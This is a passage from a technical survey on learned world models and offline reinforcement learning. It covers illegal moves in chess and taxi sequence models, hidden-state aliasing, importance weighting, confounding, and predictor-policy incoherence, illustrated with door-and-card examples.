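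This is a good objection to the claim that the model has learned an incoherent map, but the model's rollouts still contain the same illegal turns. Under this explanation, most of the failures come from histories that almost never appear in the training data. The objection applies only to the random-walk model, though. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version.

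Longer training on the same random walks also seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the data for six passes instead of one. Their standard model scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes stayed valid with random detours at 75% of steps. Adding a training objective that makes the network's internal state predictable from its previous state and the latest turn raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. Even without detours, 1.3% of the routes from the model with this added objective were invalid.

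### Chess opponents that look for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ask whether a model is sound, meaning that, under a given rule for choosing moves, it picks a legal move after every valid history that can continue. A sound model may not cover all the legal moves, since validity and completeness can conflict, as the previous section explained. Soundness also differs from I, the total probability on impossible outcomes. A model that gives 0.6 to one legal move and 0.4 to illegal ones has an I of 0.4, but it is still sound if it always plays the most probable move.

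The chess tests used 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets consist of random legal moves, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games. The other three contain skilled play: 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The basic objective is to predict the next token.

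In each test game, a program plays legal moves as White against the model, starting from one of 1,000 ten-move openings in the training data. The model replies with its most probable move. It fails if it makes an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that isn't over. The table gives failure rates for two models trained with the basic objective, under five ways of choosing White's moves.

| How White chooses among its legal moves | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess model after 60 random moves |
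|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The move the model finds most probable | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| The move the model finds least probable | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| The move that causes most errors in a readout of the board | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| The move that makes some illegal reply most probable | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

On ordinary games held back from training, both models' most probable move was legal more than 99.8% of the time. But none of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one kind of opponent succeeded almost every time. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests on 24 models with a newer architecture, LLaMA, the opponent that looks for illegal replies succeeded in 98% of games against the random-game model and 66% against the Lichess model.

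False endings account for slightly more of the random-game model's 97% failure rate than illegal moves do. For the Lichess data, it's debatable whether a false ending is an error. About 70% of those games stopped before the rules ended them, for example because a player resigned, so predicting that the game ends may be correct for the log. The tester's definition of what is valid therefore has to match what the log records. When White played the Lichess model's most probable moves, only 3% of games ended in an illegal move.

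A simple classifier applied to the network's last layer produces the readout of the board. When White used this readout to choose moves and the model replied illegally, the reply was usually illegal on the readout's board too. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the readout has little causal connection with the model's choice of move. This need not contradict the taxi experiments, where the successful edits were to earlier layers.

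### Why good games make a model look sound

When games start from familiar openings, the Lichess model looks far sounder than the random-game model. But after 60 random legal moves, the Lichess model's failure rate against the strongest opponent rises from about 39% to 86%.

The likely cause is that skilled players avoid most legal moves. As in the door log, a move may be missing because the rules forbid it or because nobody chose it. Suppose a position with 30 legal moves appears 200 times. If the players move at random, the chance that a given legal move never appears is (29/30)^200, or about 0.001, so a missing move is probably illegal. If skilled players make a certain blunder once in 100,000 times, the chance that it never appears is 0.998. Training then lowers the probability of the blunder just as it does for an illegal move. This does no harm while the game stays close to the data,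 because the model gives most of the probability to a few good moves, which are legal. In a position unlike those in the data, the model has learned little that separates illegal moves from bad ones.

Short games probably help the Lichess model too. Against an opponent that moves at random, its games lasted 50 moves on average, compared with 107 for the random-game model. A model that has learned good play presumably checkmates such an opponent quickly, which leaves fewer chances for an error.

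The moves to which the random-game model gives at least 1% probability match the legal moves more closely than the Lichess model's do. However, these results do not show that random games produce a sounder chess model. Even after 60 random moves, the Lichess model failed less often against the strongest opponent than the random-game model did from familiar openings, though the Lichess model also had more training games.

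In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) also finds that the choice of training positions matters. A small chess model trained on positions from Stockfish games made legal moves in 28.3% of checkmate puzzles, while the same network trained on puzzle positions did so in 98.5%. But the puzzle set was 244 times as large, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of position and how much from the amount of data.

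To isolate the effect of removing one kind of example, Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a model on ordinary chess games but left its predictions of replies to check out of the training objective. A player whose king is in check must respond to the threat, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal. In those positions, the model put 48% of its probability on moves that ignore the check, compared with 2% for a model with normal training. It still ranked the legal replies almost as well. The legal reply it rated most likely was the move played in 64% of cases, compared with 68% with normal training and 30% by chance.

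They also trained models on games without checks, then tested them on pairs of boards. In each pair, one of two moves was legal on the first board and only the other was legal on the second. The smallest model gave the legal move the higher probability on both boards in 65% of pairs, and a model 17 times larger did so in 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained normally. Greater size helped but didn't make up for the missing games. Adding examples helped quickly, but only in similar cases. Training the smallest model on 3,072 replies to knight checks raised the total probability it gave to legal replies to such checks from 0.57 to 0.90. When the only legal reply was to block the check, which is never possible against a knight, that probability fell from 0.39 to 0.35.

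### Training on all the legal moves

If the trouble is that a log shows only the moves people chose, one remedy is to train on the rules directly. Balogh and Jelasity's probability-distribution objective does this. Instead of the move actually played, the target is an equal probability for every square with a movable piece, and then for every square that the chosen piece can reach. (Their two remaining objectives add the task of predicting the board to each of the others, which made little difference.)

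They conclude that this objective has a positive effect, but their main results table seems to show the opposite. Against random moves, the failure rate rises from 67% to 87% for the model trained on 10 million random games, and from 11% to 91% for the Lichess model.

The explanation is that many of these models break down as soon as a game passes 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. A model that learns to treat all legal moves alike has no tendency to finish a game, so its games probably reach that limit more often. Before that point it follows the rules better, at least with plenty of data. The opponent that looks for illegal replies beat both versions of the 10-million-game model at least 97% of the time, but it needed an average of 81 moves against the version with the new objective and 52 against the other. In held-out Lichess games, the new objective reduced the share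 of illegal predictions from 0.15% to 0.02%. With only 500,000 skilled games, it made the model fail more often and earlier against random moves.

So the objective helps a model learn the rules when it has enough data, but it doesn't make the model reliable in games longer than those it trained on. The LLaMA versions could still predict legal moves beyond 150, which suggests that the sudden breakdown depends partly on how the older networks encode a token's place in the sequence.

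### What one illegal move proves

A model is sound only if its replies are legal after every valid history, so a single illegal reply disproves soundness but doesn't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The 97% in the table is the share of openings from which an opponent with access to the rules and the model's probabilities found an error at some point in the game. On held-out random games, the same model's error rate is 0.14% per move. If errors were independent, about 13% of games of 97 moves, the average length in that data, would contain at least one.

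Rollouts fall between these cases, because the model's own moves shape the history. When the models played both sides after the opening, the random-game model broke the rules in 26% of games and the Lichess model in 43%. In games where White plays the Lichess model's most probable moves, the model's failure rate rises from 29% to 62% when it samples from its four most probable tokens. A planner searches for high predicted reward, and that search may lead it to the model's errors even though it isn't looking for illegal moves.

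A search that finds few failures does little to prove that a model is sound. For example, a tester who relied on the board readout would have seen the Lichess model fail in 6% of games and might have called it nearly sound.

If the rules can be written down, a program can also check each prediction before anyone uses it. Tang tried this with RedPajama, a general language model that gave a legal move in 19.3% of chess positions. With up to ten attempts, it found at least one legal move in 50.8%. When a chess program rejected bad attempts and explained why, the figure rose to 95.3%. Most logs don't come with written rules, so their users need other ways to detect impossible predictions.

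## When the log leaves out a variable that matters

In the taxi and chess tests, the recorded moves determine the true state, so anyone with the street map can work out where the taxi is. In many logs they don't, because outcomes also depend on something that nobody recorded or that the model doesn't take as input. A model can then produce impossible rollouts even if the log contains every observation and action an unlimited number of times. This happens even when the people who chose the logged actions used only recorded information. (If they used unrecorded information, their decisions are also confounded with the outcomes, which causes further trouble.)

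### Averages over hidden states

Write o for the current observation, a for the action, s for the hidden state and o′ for the next observation. Among the logged steps with observation o and action a, the hidden state was s in a share p(s | o, a). In those cases the environment returned o′ with probability p(o′ | s, a). Adding up over the hidden states gives

p(o′ | o, a) = Σ p(s | o, a) p(o′ | s, a), summed over every hidden state s.

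The factor p(o′ | s, a) describes the environment and stays the same whichever policy collects the data. The factor p(s | o, a) is the distribution of hidden states given the observation and action, and it depends on the earlier actions. Unlimited data therefore gives the exact distribution for the behaviour policy, which may be wrong for any other policy.

Suppose the model's only input is the door the visitor is trying. If half the visitors collected a card, the formula gives "A opens" a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If 90 in 100 did, it gives 0.9, although the locks are the same. Researchers call it state aliasing when states that lead to different outcomes give the model the same input.

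With half the visitors holding cards, a rollout opens each door with probability 0.5, independently of the other door. One door opens and the other refuses in half of these two-door rollouts, which is impossible. In a building with k such doors, only "all open" and "all refuse" are possible, and each has probability 2^−k in the model. The impossible share is therefore

1 − 2^(1−k),

which is 75% for three doors, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. Checking single steps against new data would not reveal the problem, because each door really does open for half the visitors. A tester has to compare the results at two doors.

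### What earlier observations reveal

The error disappears if the model's input includes the result at door A. In the log, B always opens after A has opened and always stays shut after A has stayed shut. The model therefore learns that B opens with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and every two-door rollout it generates could really happen.

The general method is to update a belief. For a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of an environment with hidden states, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* describes the update by Bayes' rule:

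new belief in s′ ∝ p(o′ | s′, a) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s, summed over every s.

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need dividing by their total. For example, when door A opens, the rule multiplies the belief in "no card" by 0, so the belief in the card becomes 1.

Zhang and Jiang (2025) point out in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs* that conditioning on the full recorded history also removes the dependence on the behaviour policy. The joint probability of a recorded history and a hidden state is a product of factors from the environment and the policy. If the policy used only recorded information, its factors are the same for every hidden state, so they cancel when we divide by the probability of the history to get the probability of the hidden state given that history.

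A longer history can't help if the hidden variable hasn't affected anything recorded in it. Suppose the log omits the desk and door A is unlocked, so it opens for everyone. After "A opened", door B opens for half the visitors, and more records of door A can't improve on a prediction of 0.5. Both outcomes are possible given the record, but the prediction reflects the share of cardholders in the log, so it would be wrong for a policy under which more visitors collect cards.

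Cutting the history short makes the prediction depend on the behaviour policy again. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) defines an approximate belief that uses only the most recent observations and actions, which requires an assumed distribution over the hidden state at the start of the window. If the window begins at door B, that assumption alone determines the prediction for B, and an analyst who takes the distribution from the log gets the behaviour policy's mix of hidden states again.

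Some models replace the history with a learned summary. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) trains a language model on fixed trajectories to write this summary as text. The paper calls a summary sufficient if it keeps everything in the past that is relevant to the next observation, and notes that this is weaker than requiring it to keep what is relevant to all later observations. If door A is unlocked, a summary written at the desk can omit the card and still predict A perfectly, but a rollout that continues from that summary alone can't predict B. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that memory can also go out of date. If a guard cancels a visitor's card between the doors, "A opened" is no longer reliable evidence about B.

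### Correcting the mix with weights

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new policy would do from data that another policy produced. State aliasing, where different states look the same in the data, can reverse its conclusions. *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) gives an example with two moves, each "up" or "down". The first move gives no reward and leads to one of two states that look the same. Going up on the second move gives a reward of +10 if the first move was up, and −10 if it was down. A model trained on data from the policy "up, up" therefore predicts +10 for going up on the second move, while a model trained on data from "down, up" predicts −10.

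Data on both first moves does not solve the problem. If the loggers go up first 90% of the time and always go up second, the average reward for the second move is +8. The model then predicts a return of +8 for "down, up", but the true return is −10.

The remedy that Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva propose is to reweight the log so that it resembles data from the new policy. Each logged step t gets the weight

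ρₜ = product over steps j up to t of π_new(aⱼ | oⱼ) / π_log(aⱼ | oⱼ),

where π_new and π_log are the probabilities with which the new policy and the behaviour policy choose the recorded action. The importance-weighted model then replaces counts with sums of weights:

p̂(o′ | o, a) = (sum of ρ over steps with o, a and o′) / (sum of ρ over steps with o and a).

The estimated reward for each transition is a weighted average of the logged rewards in the same way.

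The paper proves two consistency theorems. As the log grows, the weighted model converges to the model that unlimited data from the new policy would give, and the new policy's expected return in the weighted model converges to its true expected return. Both theorems require the behaviour policy to have some minimum probability of taking any action that the new policy might take.

Suppose 90% of the logged visitors to the building collected a card, and the new policy collects one 10% of the time. Each visit with a card gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each visit without one gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. In a log of 100 visits, the 90 with a card have a total weight of 10, and the 10 without one have a total weight of 90. The weighted model therefore gives "A opens" a probability of 10/(10 + 90) = 0.1, which is correct for the new policy. The same calculation gives 0.1 for door B.

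| Result under the new policy | Real building | Weighted model | Unweighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors open | 10% | 1% | 81% |
| One opens and one refuses | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Both doors refuse | 90% | 81% | 1% |
| Average number of doors opened | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

If the reward is 1 for each door that opens, the weighted model gives exactly the right expected return, yet 18% of its rollouts are impossible. (The figure is 27% if the rollout includes the choice at the desk, because some rollouts then show a cardholder whom both doors refuse.)

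The return can be right despite the impossible rollouts because it depends only on how often each kind of step occurs on average. The weighted model gets those averages right, even though it joins steps that never occur in the same visit. Quantities that depend on a whole visit can still be wrong. For example, an analyst who counts rollouts to estimate the chance of getting through both doors would get 1% instead of 10%.

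The weights are also correct for only one policy. If the new policy collected a card half the time, the right probability for door A would be 0.5, and the model would need new weights. A planner that compares many policies would have to re-estimate the model for each one. A model that takes the desk choice as input avoids this, because the doors respond to a cardholder the same way under every policy.

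### Keeping only the recent weights

Long products of ratios vary a great deal, so analysts often keep only the c most recent ratios, which Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva call weight clipping. In the building, only the desk choice has a ratio other than 1. Counting the current action, the desk choice is the second most recent action at door A and the third most recent at door B. With c = 2, the model gives the correct 0.1 for A but goes back to 0.9 for B, because the desk ratio has been dropped.

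The experiments show the same trade-off. In a graph where the last k steps determine what comes next, keeping fewer than k ratios caused errors in the model, while keeping more caused almost none. In a task where a point moves around a plane, a small c gave more bias and less variance. Chaudhari and colleagues also estimated returns on four simulated tasks, including a version of CartPole, which involves balancing a pole, and simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Breakout. On most of them, the unweighted model had an error that more data did not remove. The weighted models became more accurate with more data, and clipping often helped, even on Asterix, where episodes last about 100 steps.

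Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024) took the idea further in a second paper, *Abstract Reward Processes*. They deliberately sort the states into a small number of groups and model only the transitions between groups. They prove that any such grouping preserves a policy's expected return, provided the transition frequencies come from that policy. Clipping adds no bias in the limit of unlimited data if, given the c most recent groups, earlier ones don't help predict the next.

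*Abstract Reward Processes* tests many combinations of grouping and clipping on CartPole, Asterix and a simulation of sepsis treatment built from hospital records. The best combination beat every existing method in all twelve comparisons. For sepsis, it reduced 747 states to 16 groups, and its error was about a tenth of the best existing method's. However, picking the best combination requires the true return, which an offline user doesn't have. The median combination, which is closer to what such a user could expect, won seven of the twelve comparisons. The method also needs the probabilities with which the loggers chose their actions, and the paper offers no principled way to choose the grouping or the clipping parameter c.

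### What long products of weights cost

Weighting makes a log less informative than its size suggests. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a common measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 100 visits with weights of 1/9 and 9, this is 10,000/811, or about 12. If each visit involved five independent choices like the one at the desk, the loss would compound, and a log of 100,000 visits would be worth only about 3 visits.

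Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that this can happen in a trivial problem with one state and two actions, where the loggers choose between the actions at random. Even a fairly small log shows what each action does. But if the new policy always takes the same action for 20 steps, only about one logged trajectory in a million matches it, and all the others get a weight of zero. This exponential growth in variance is called the "curse of horizon".

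The log may not show how large the variance is. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the exact variance of the weights is 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance is about 80,000 times higher for 64. The trajectories with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) reports the opposite symptom, values so large that they overflowed the computer's number format and became infinite.

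Analysts who don't know the loggers' probabilities have to estimate them, which can help. Suppose visitors collect a card with probability 0.9, but only 87 of the 100 in the log did. Weights based on the true probability give "A opens" 0.076 under the new policy. Weights based on the observed share, 0.1/0.87 and 0.9/0.13, give exactly 0.1, because they correct for the chance difference between the 87 visitors who collected a card and the 90 expected.

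In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for environments without hidden states. In large samples, estimating the behaviour policy reduces the variance of ordinary importance sampling, and letting the estimate depend on a longer history reduces it further. In small samples, this estimation adds bias, and their bound on that bias grows exponentially with the number of steps.

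Evaluating a policy is easier if the influence of old hidden states fades. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, weight by only part of the history to estimate a policy's long-run average reward. Their error falls as a power of the number of observations, and it falls faster when the logged and evaluated policies are similar and the influence of old states fades quickly. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate from those assumptions alone. In the building, however, a card matters at every door, so its influence doesn't fade during a visit.

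### Learning the hidden state

Another approach is to fit a model with hidden states. Suppose the log omits the desk, and half the recorded visits are "both open" and half are "both refuse". The best model without memory gives each kind of visit a probability of 1/4. A model with two hidden states, one where every door opens and one where every door refuses, gives each a probability of 1/2. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the hidden states even though no card appears in the log. Each rollout from this model draws the hidden state once and keeps it for the whole visit, so the model never produces an impossible visit.

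*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies maximum likelihood to sequences of images and actions. The method learns to infer hidden symbolic states from the images while also learning how those states change.

Zhang and Jiang prove that a hidden-state model fitted by maximum likelihood can evaluate, without an exponential amount of data, policies that depend on the whole history. The proof assumes that the set of candidate models includes the true one, that the log covers a sufficient range of beliefs, and that the observations reveal enough about the hidden state. If the hidden state is revealed only by a series of later observations, the proof also requires a behaviour policy that ignores the past. It is an open question whether the result holds without that last condition.

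The guarantee can fail when there are too many hidden states, because histories missing from the log become a problem again. In Zhang and Jiang's counterexample, the final reward depends only on the last action, left or right. Two candidate models have a separate hidden state for every sequence of past actions. One matches the real environment, and the other differs only after an unbroken run of rights. If the loggers choose actions at random and the sequence is long, that run will almost certainly be missing from the log, so both models fit the log equally well. But their predictions for the policy of always going right are completely different.

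Recent systems infer hidden states with neural networks. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, divided the control of simulated robots among several agents, each with only part of the observations, and removed the full state from the data. A recurrent network, which updates an internal state at each step, inferred a shared state from the recorded histories. Compared with three other methods, policies trained in the resulting model had the highest average return in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset. Because the methods differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't show how much the inferred state contributed.

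In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hidden state more directly, using models that predict the next screen of a phone app. They built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. In each pair, the current screen and the next action are identical, but the earlier steps differ and so does the correct next screen. For example, the user may have copied different text to the clipboard in each situation, which isn't visible until they paste it. The table shows how often three existing models predicted both members of a pair correctly.

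| Information given to the model | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus the raw history | 16% | 15% | 5% |
| State inferred from the best memory system's notes | 35% | 37% | 31% |
| State inferred by a network trained on true states | 77% | 76% | 60% |
| True state | 87% | 89% | 70% |

The zeros are inevitable, because a deterministic model can't produce two different outputs for the same input. The models given raw history had learned to predict from the current screen, and the researchers did not retrain them, so their low scores don't show that history is of little use. In a further test, the language model that read the memory systems' notes sometimes gave the wrong current state even when the notes correctly recorded what had happened to each of two objects. The network in the fourth row did much better,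 but its training required true states, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

Recurrent memory doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the relevant distinctions either. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, added a training objective that separates predicted futures with different outcomes, even when they look alike. In a maze whose corridors look nearly identical, this raised the success rate to 78.9%, compared with 67.3% for the best of five other models. The outcome labels came from the simulator's hidden state. Zhou and Zhang suggest using object trackers or records of task success instead in the real world, but these only help if they capture the difference that the camera images don't show.

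## When the logged decisions relied on unrecorded information

The weights in the previous section give the right answer only if the people in the log chose their actions using only recorded information. Suppose the log omits the desk, half the visitors have a card, and visitors without one know door A won't open for them, so they leave without trying it. Every recorded attempt then succeeds, and a model fitted to the log predicts that door A opens with probability 1. If a guard picked visitors at random and made them try the door, it would open for only half of them.

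The card is a confounder because it influences both the visitor's decision and the door's response. The logged success rate therefore depends on who tries the door as well as how the door responds.

### Conditioning and intervention

The notation p(o | a) means the probability of outcome o among the cases where action a occurred. The notation p(o | do(a)) means the probability of o when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of the hidden state. Finding the first is called conditioning on the action, and finding the second means treating the action as an intervention. Both are averages over the hidden state s:

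p(o | a) = Σ p(s | a) p(o | s, a)

p(o | do(a)) = Σ p(s) p(o | s, a)

Only the first factor differs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a visitor who chose to try the door has a card is

p(card | try) = p(try | card) p(card) / p(try) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

The two predictions are therefore

p(opens | try) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

p(opens | do(try)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

A visitor's choice reveals the card only if the visitor chose freely, not on the guard's order. A planner that uses the model is in the same position as the guard, so the actions it picks reveal nothing about the card.

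I, the total probability on impossible outcomes, is zero here, as it was earlier when the log omitted the desk. But for a visitor without a card, the model puts all its probability on something that can't happen. When the door doesn't open, the resulting history isn't in the log, so the model's next prediction is unsupported too.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a share e of the visitors without cards try the door anyway. The success rate among recorded attempts is then 1/(1 + e), which is 0.91 if e is 0.1. We can estimate that rate more precisely from a billion attempts than from a thousand, and a larger model can fit it more closely, but it is the wrong number unless e is 1, meaning that visitors ignore their cards when deciding whether to try the door.

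The log doesn't determine p(opens | do(try)). As with the two buildings described earlier, unlocked doors could have produced the same log, and this probability would then be 1.

### A model's own actions as false evidence

So far a planner has supplied the actions. A model trained on whole logs can also predict the next action, so engineers sometimes use it as a policy by repeatedly sampling an action from its prediction, carrying it out and adding it to the history. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model's own actions can then become false evidence.

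In the smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but without data on where the prize was, picks each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, because the expert's box always did. The correct probability is 1/2, by the same calculation as for the door.

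This error can last for many steps. Ortega and colleagues also consider a bandit, a slot machine with five arms in this case. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When the expert pulls arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best, rather than any other given arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies these odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3. A model that treats its own pulls as the expert's therefore updates the odds as follows.

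| Result of the model's pull of arm 3 | Odds if the pull counts as evidence | Odds if the pull is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| It doesn't pay | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

In the middle column, even a failure raises the odds of the arm that failed. In one 20-round run, a model that conditioned on its own actions pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although that arm produced a reward only five times. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs of this kind. When the model treated its past actions as interventions, it pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs. The odds explain why a model settles on a wrong arm, but six runs are too few to measure how often this happens.

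The problem disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew. If a camera shows the card, conditioning on the action adds no information about it. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small in many practical tasks.

### Correction by a live expert

One proposed training scheme uses two error signals when the observations reveal too little. The "factual" signal penalises the model for giving low probability to the observation that the environment returned. For the "counterfactual" signal, the model predicts what the expert would do, then samples and carries out its own action. An expert who can see the hidden variable then says what the right action would have been, and the penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to that action. The model's own action is not penalised, but it is added to the history.

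The model selects its actions without access to the hidden variable, so its past actions in this training data contain no information about that variable beyond what is in the observations. The network therefore learns to predict as if those actions were interventions.

The scheme needs an expert who can respond during training. DAgger, an older method, also asks an expert to label situations the learner reaches, but it does so to reduce distribution shift, and those labels matter less when the learner already predicts the expert well. When the expert relies on a variable the learner can't see, the expert's answers remain necessary however accurate the predictor is.

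A fixed log can't provide these answers. If the expert in a recorded trajectory opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the rest of the trajectory no longer applies. Another trajectory that begins with box 2 may come from a game where the prize was somewhere else. The problem remains even if the log contains every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues leave the offline case as an open problem and say only that it requires assumptions about the confounder.

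### Predictions that assume poor later play

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same false evidence with a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader always profits, so a model trained on the trades alone predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. But if rises and falls are equally likely, the model's own trades lose half the time.

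They also identify a separate problem that can occur without hidden observations. In their three-card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds earn a reward of 1. A heart in the first round earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence earns nothing. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose the log comes from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they earn the reward 1/4 of the time, because they need two more diamonds. After a first heart, they earn it 1/2 of the time. Among the games that earned the reward, the share that began with a diamond is

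(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3,

and the other 2/3 began with a heart. An engineer who wants good play can ask the model for the actions that accompany a reward. It then opens with a heart 2/3 of the time. Yet if it did open with a diamond, the same request would produce two more diamonds and a certain reward. The first prediction is correct for the random players but wrong for the model's own play. Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence".

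### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes this incoherence. In each round, the model plays, the engineer keeps the games that earned the reward, and the model trains on them. If the first policy gives every action some probability in every state, the policies converge to an optimal one. In the three-card game, from the first round of retraining onward, the model always plays diamonds after a first diamond, so a first diamond becomes twice as likely to earn the reward as a first heart. The odds of opening with a diamond then double each time, and its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. The proof covers games with a finite number of states, actions and steps, and ignores sampling error.

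Retraining can also remove the false evidence from a hidden variable, without an expert. When a model that can't see the cards sends visitors to door A, half of them fail to get in, so the new attempts show the interventional probability of 0.5. These attempts must be real interactions, with the hidden variable drawn afresh and independently of the model's choice. Simulated rollouts don't work because every simulated attempt succeeds, so retraining on them would reinforce the error. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about language models that learn from web text containing their own output.

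The engineer has to train on the new attempts alone or mark who chose each action, because simply adding the new attempts to the old log isn't enough. If 900 old attempts all succeeded and 50 of 100 new ones did, the combined success rate is still 95%.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with small transformers. One game involves a padlock with 15 switches. Ten have the same correct position in every game, and the correct positions of the other five change. The experts in the log know the whole code, so they flip each wrong switch once and the lock opens. The model can learn only the ten fixed positions. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, flipping them one after another tests four of the eight combinations. Yet the model predicted with near certainty that the lock would open after the third flip, because experts flip all three only when all three are wrong.

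The error is the divergence between the model's predicted probability of success and the true one. Retraining on the model's own attempts reduced it from 1.386 to 0.177. The first figure is the natural logarithm of 4, the divergence for a model that is certain of an outcome with a true probability of 1/4. Accuracy in finding the code, however, rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained from scratch on random play reached 0.05%, so the expert log was still useful for learning the fixed part of the code.

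The second experiment used a Decision Transformer, a model that takes the desired result as an input and predicts actions that go with it. It learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played against random opponents with "win" as the desired result. After two rounds of retraining on 10,000 of its own games, its average score, with a draw counting as half a win, rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. When the model moved first, the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit, so the experiment supports the claim about performance better than the claim about coherence.

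### Confounding that the model's design creates

Confounding can occur even when a log contains everything that influenced the decisions, if the model ignores part of it. Predicting every camera image takes a lot of computation, so some planning systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, use a model that takes the planned actions as input but skips the observations in between. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that the skipped observations become confounders if the behaviour policy used them.

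In their example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But if the logged agent hugged mostly teddies, a model that doesn't take the kind of bear as input predicts a reward near 1 for hugging. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner using this model still chooses the forest. Staying at home is better, because even an agent that sees the bear before deciding gets only 0.5 on average in the forest.

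The error grows as the logged agent improves, since a skilled agent's actions reveal more about what it saw. Rezende and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the models that 500 randomly generated policies would produce.

Their correction uses a variable z that stands between what the agent knows and what it does, such as the action it intended before a random override. If z carries all the influence of the agent's knowledge on the action, then

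p(o | do(a)) = Σ p(z) p(o | z, a), summed over every z.

Suppose the building's log records each visitor's intention, and a guard occasionally overrides that intention at random. Door A never opens for visitors who meant to leave but were made to try it. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, even though the log doesn't record who has a card. Without the overrides, the log would contain no attempts by visitors who meant to leave, so the second term would be unknown.

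In a simulated maze where food appears at random on the left or right, the uncorrected model's rollouts contained food too often, while the corrected model's contained it about half the time, which is the correct rate. In a simplified Pac-Man game, search earned visibly less reward with the uncorrected model than with the corrected one. The method suits systems whose designers control the agent that collects the data, because it needs a record of what the agent intended before a random override. Hospital records rarely include what a doctor intended, and doctors' decisions usually aren't overridden at random.

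*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found over-optimistic predictions in robot models but did not identify a causal mechanism. Confounding could produce such predictions, but so could a shortage of failed attempts in the data.

### Information that is logged but unavailable in use

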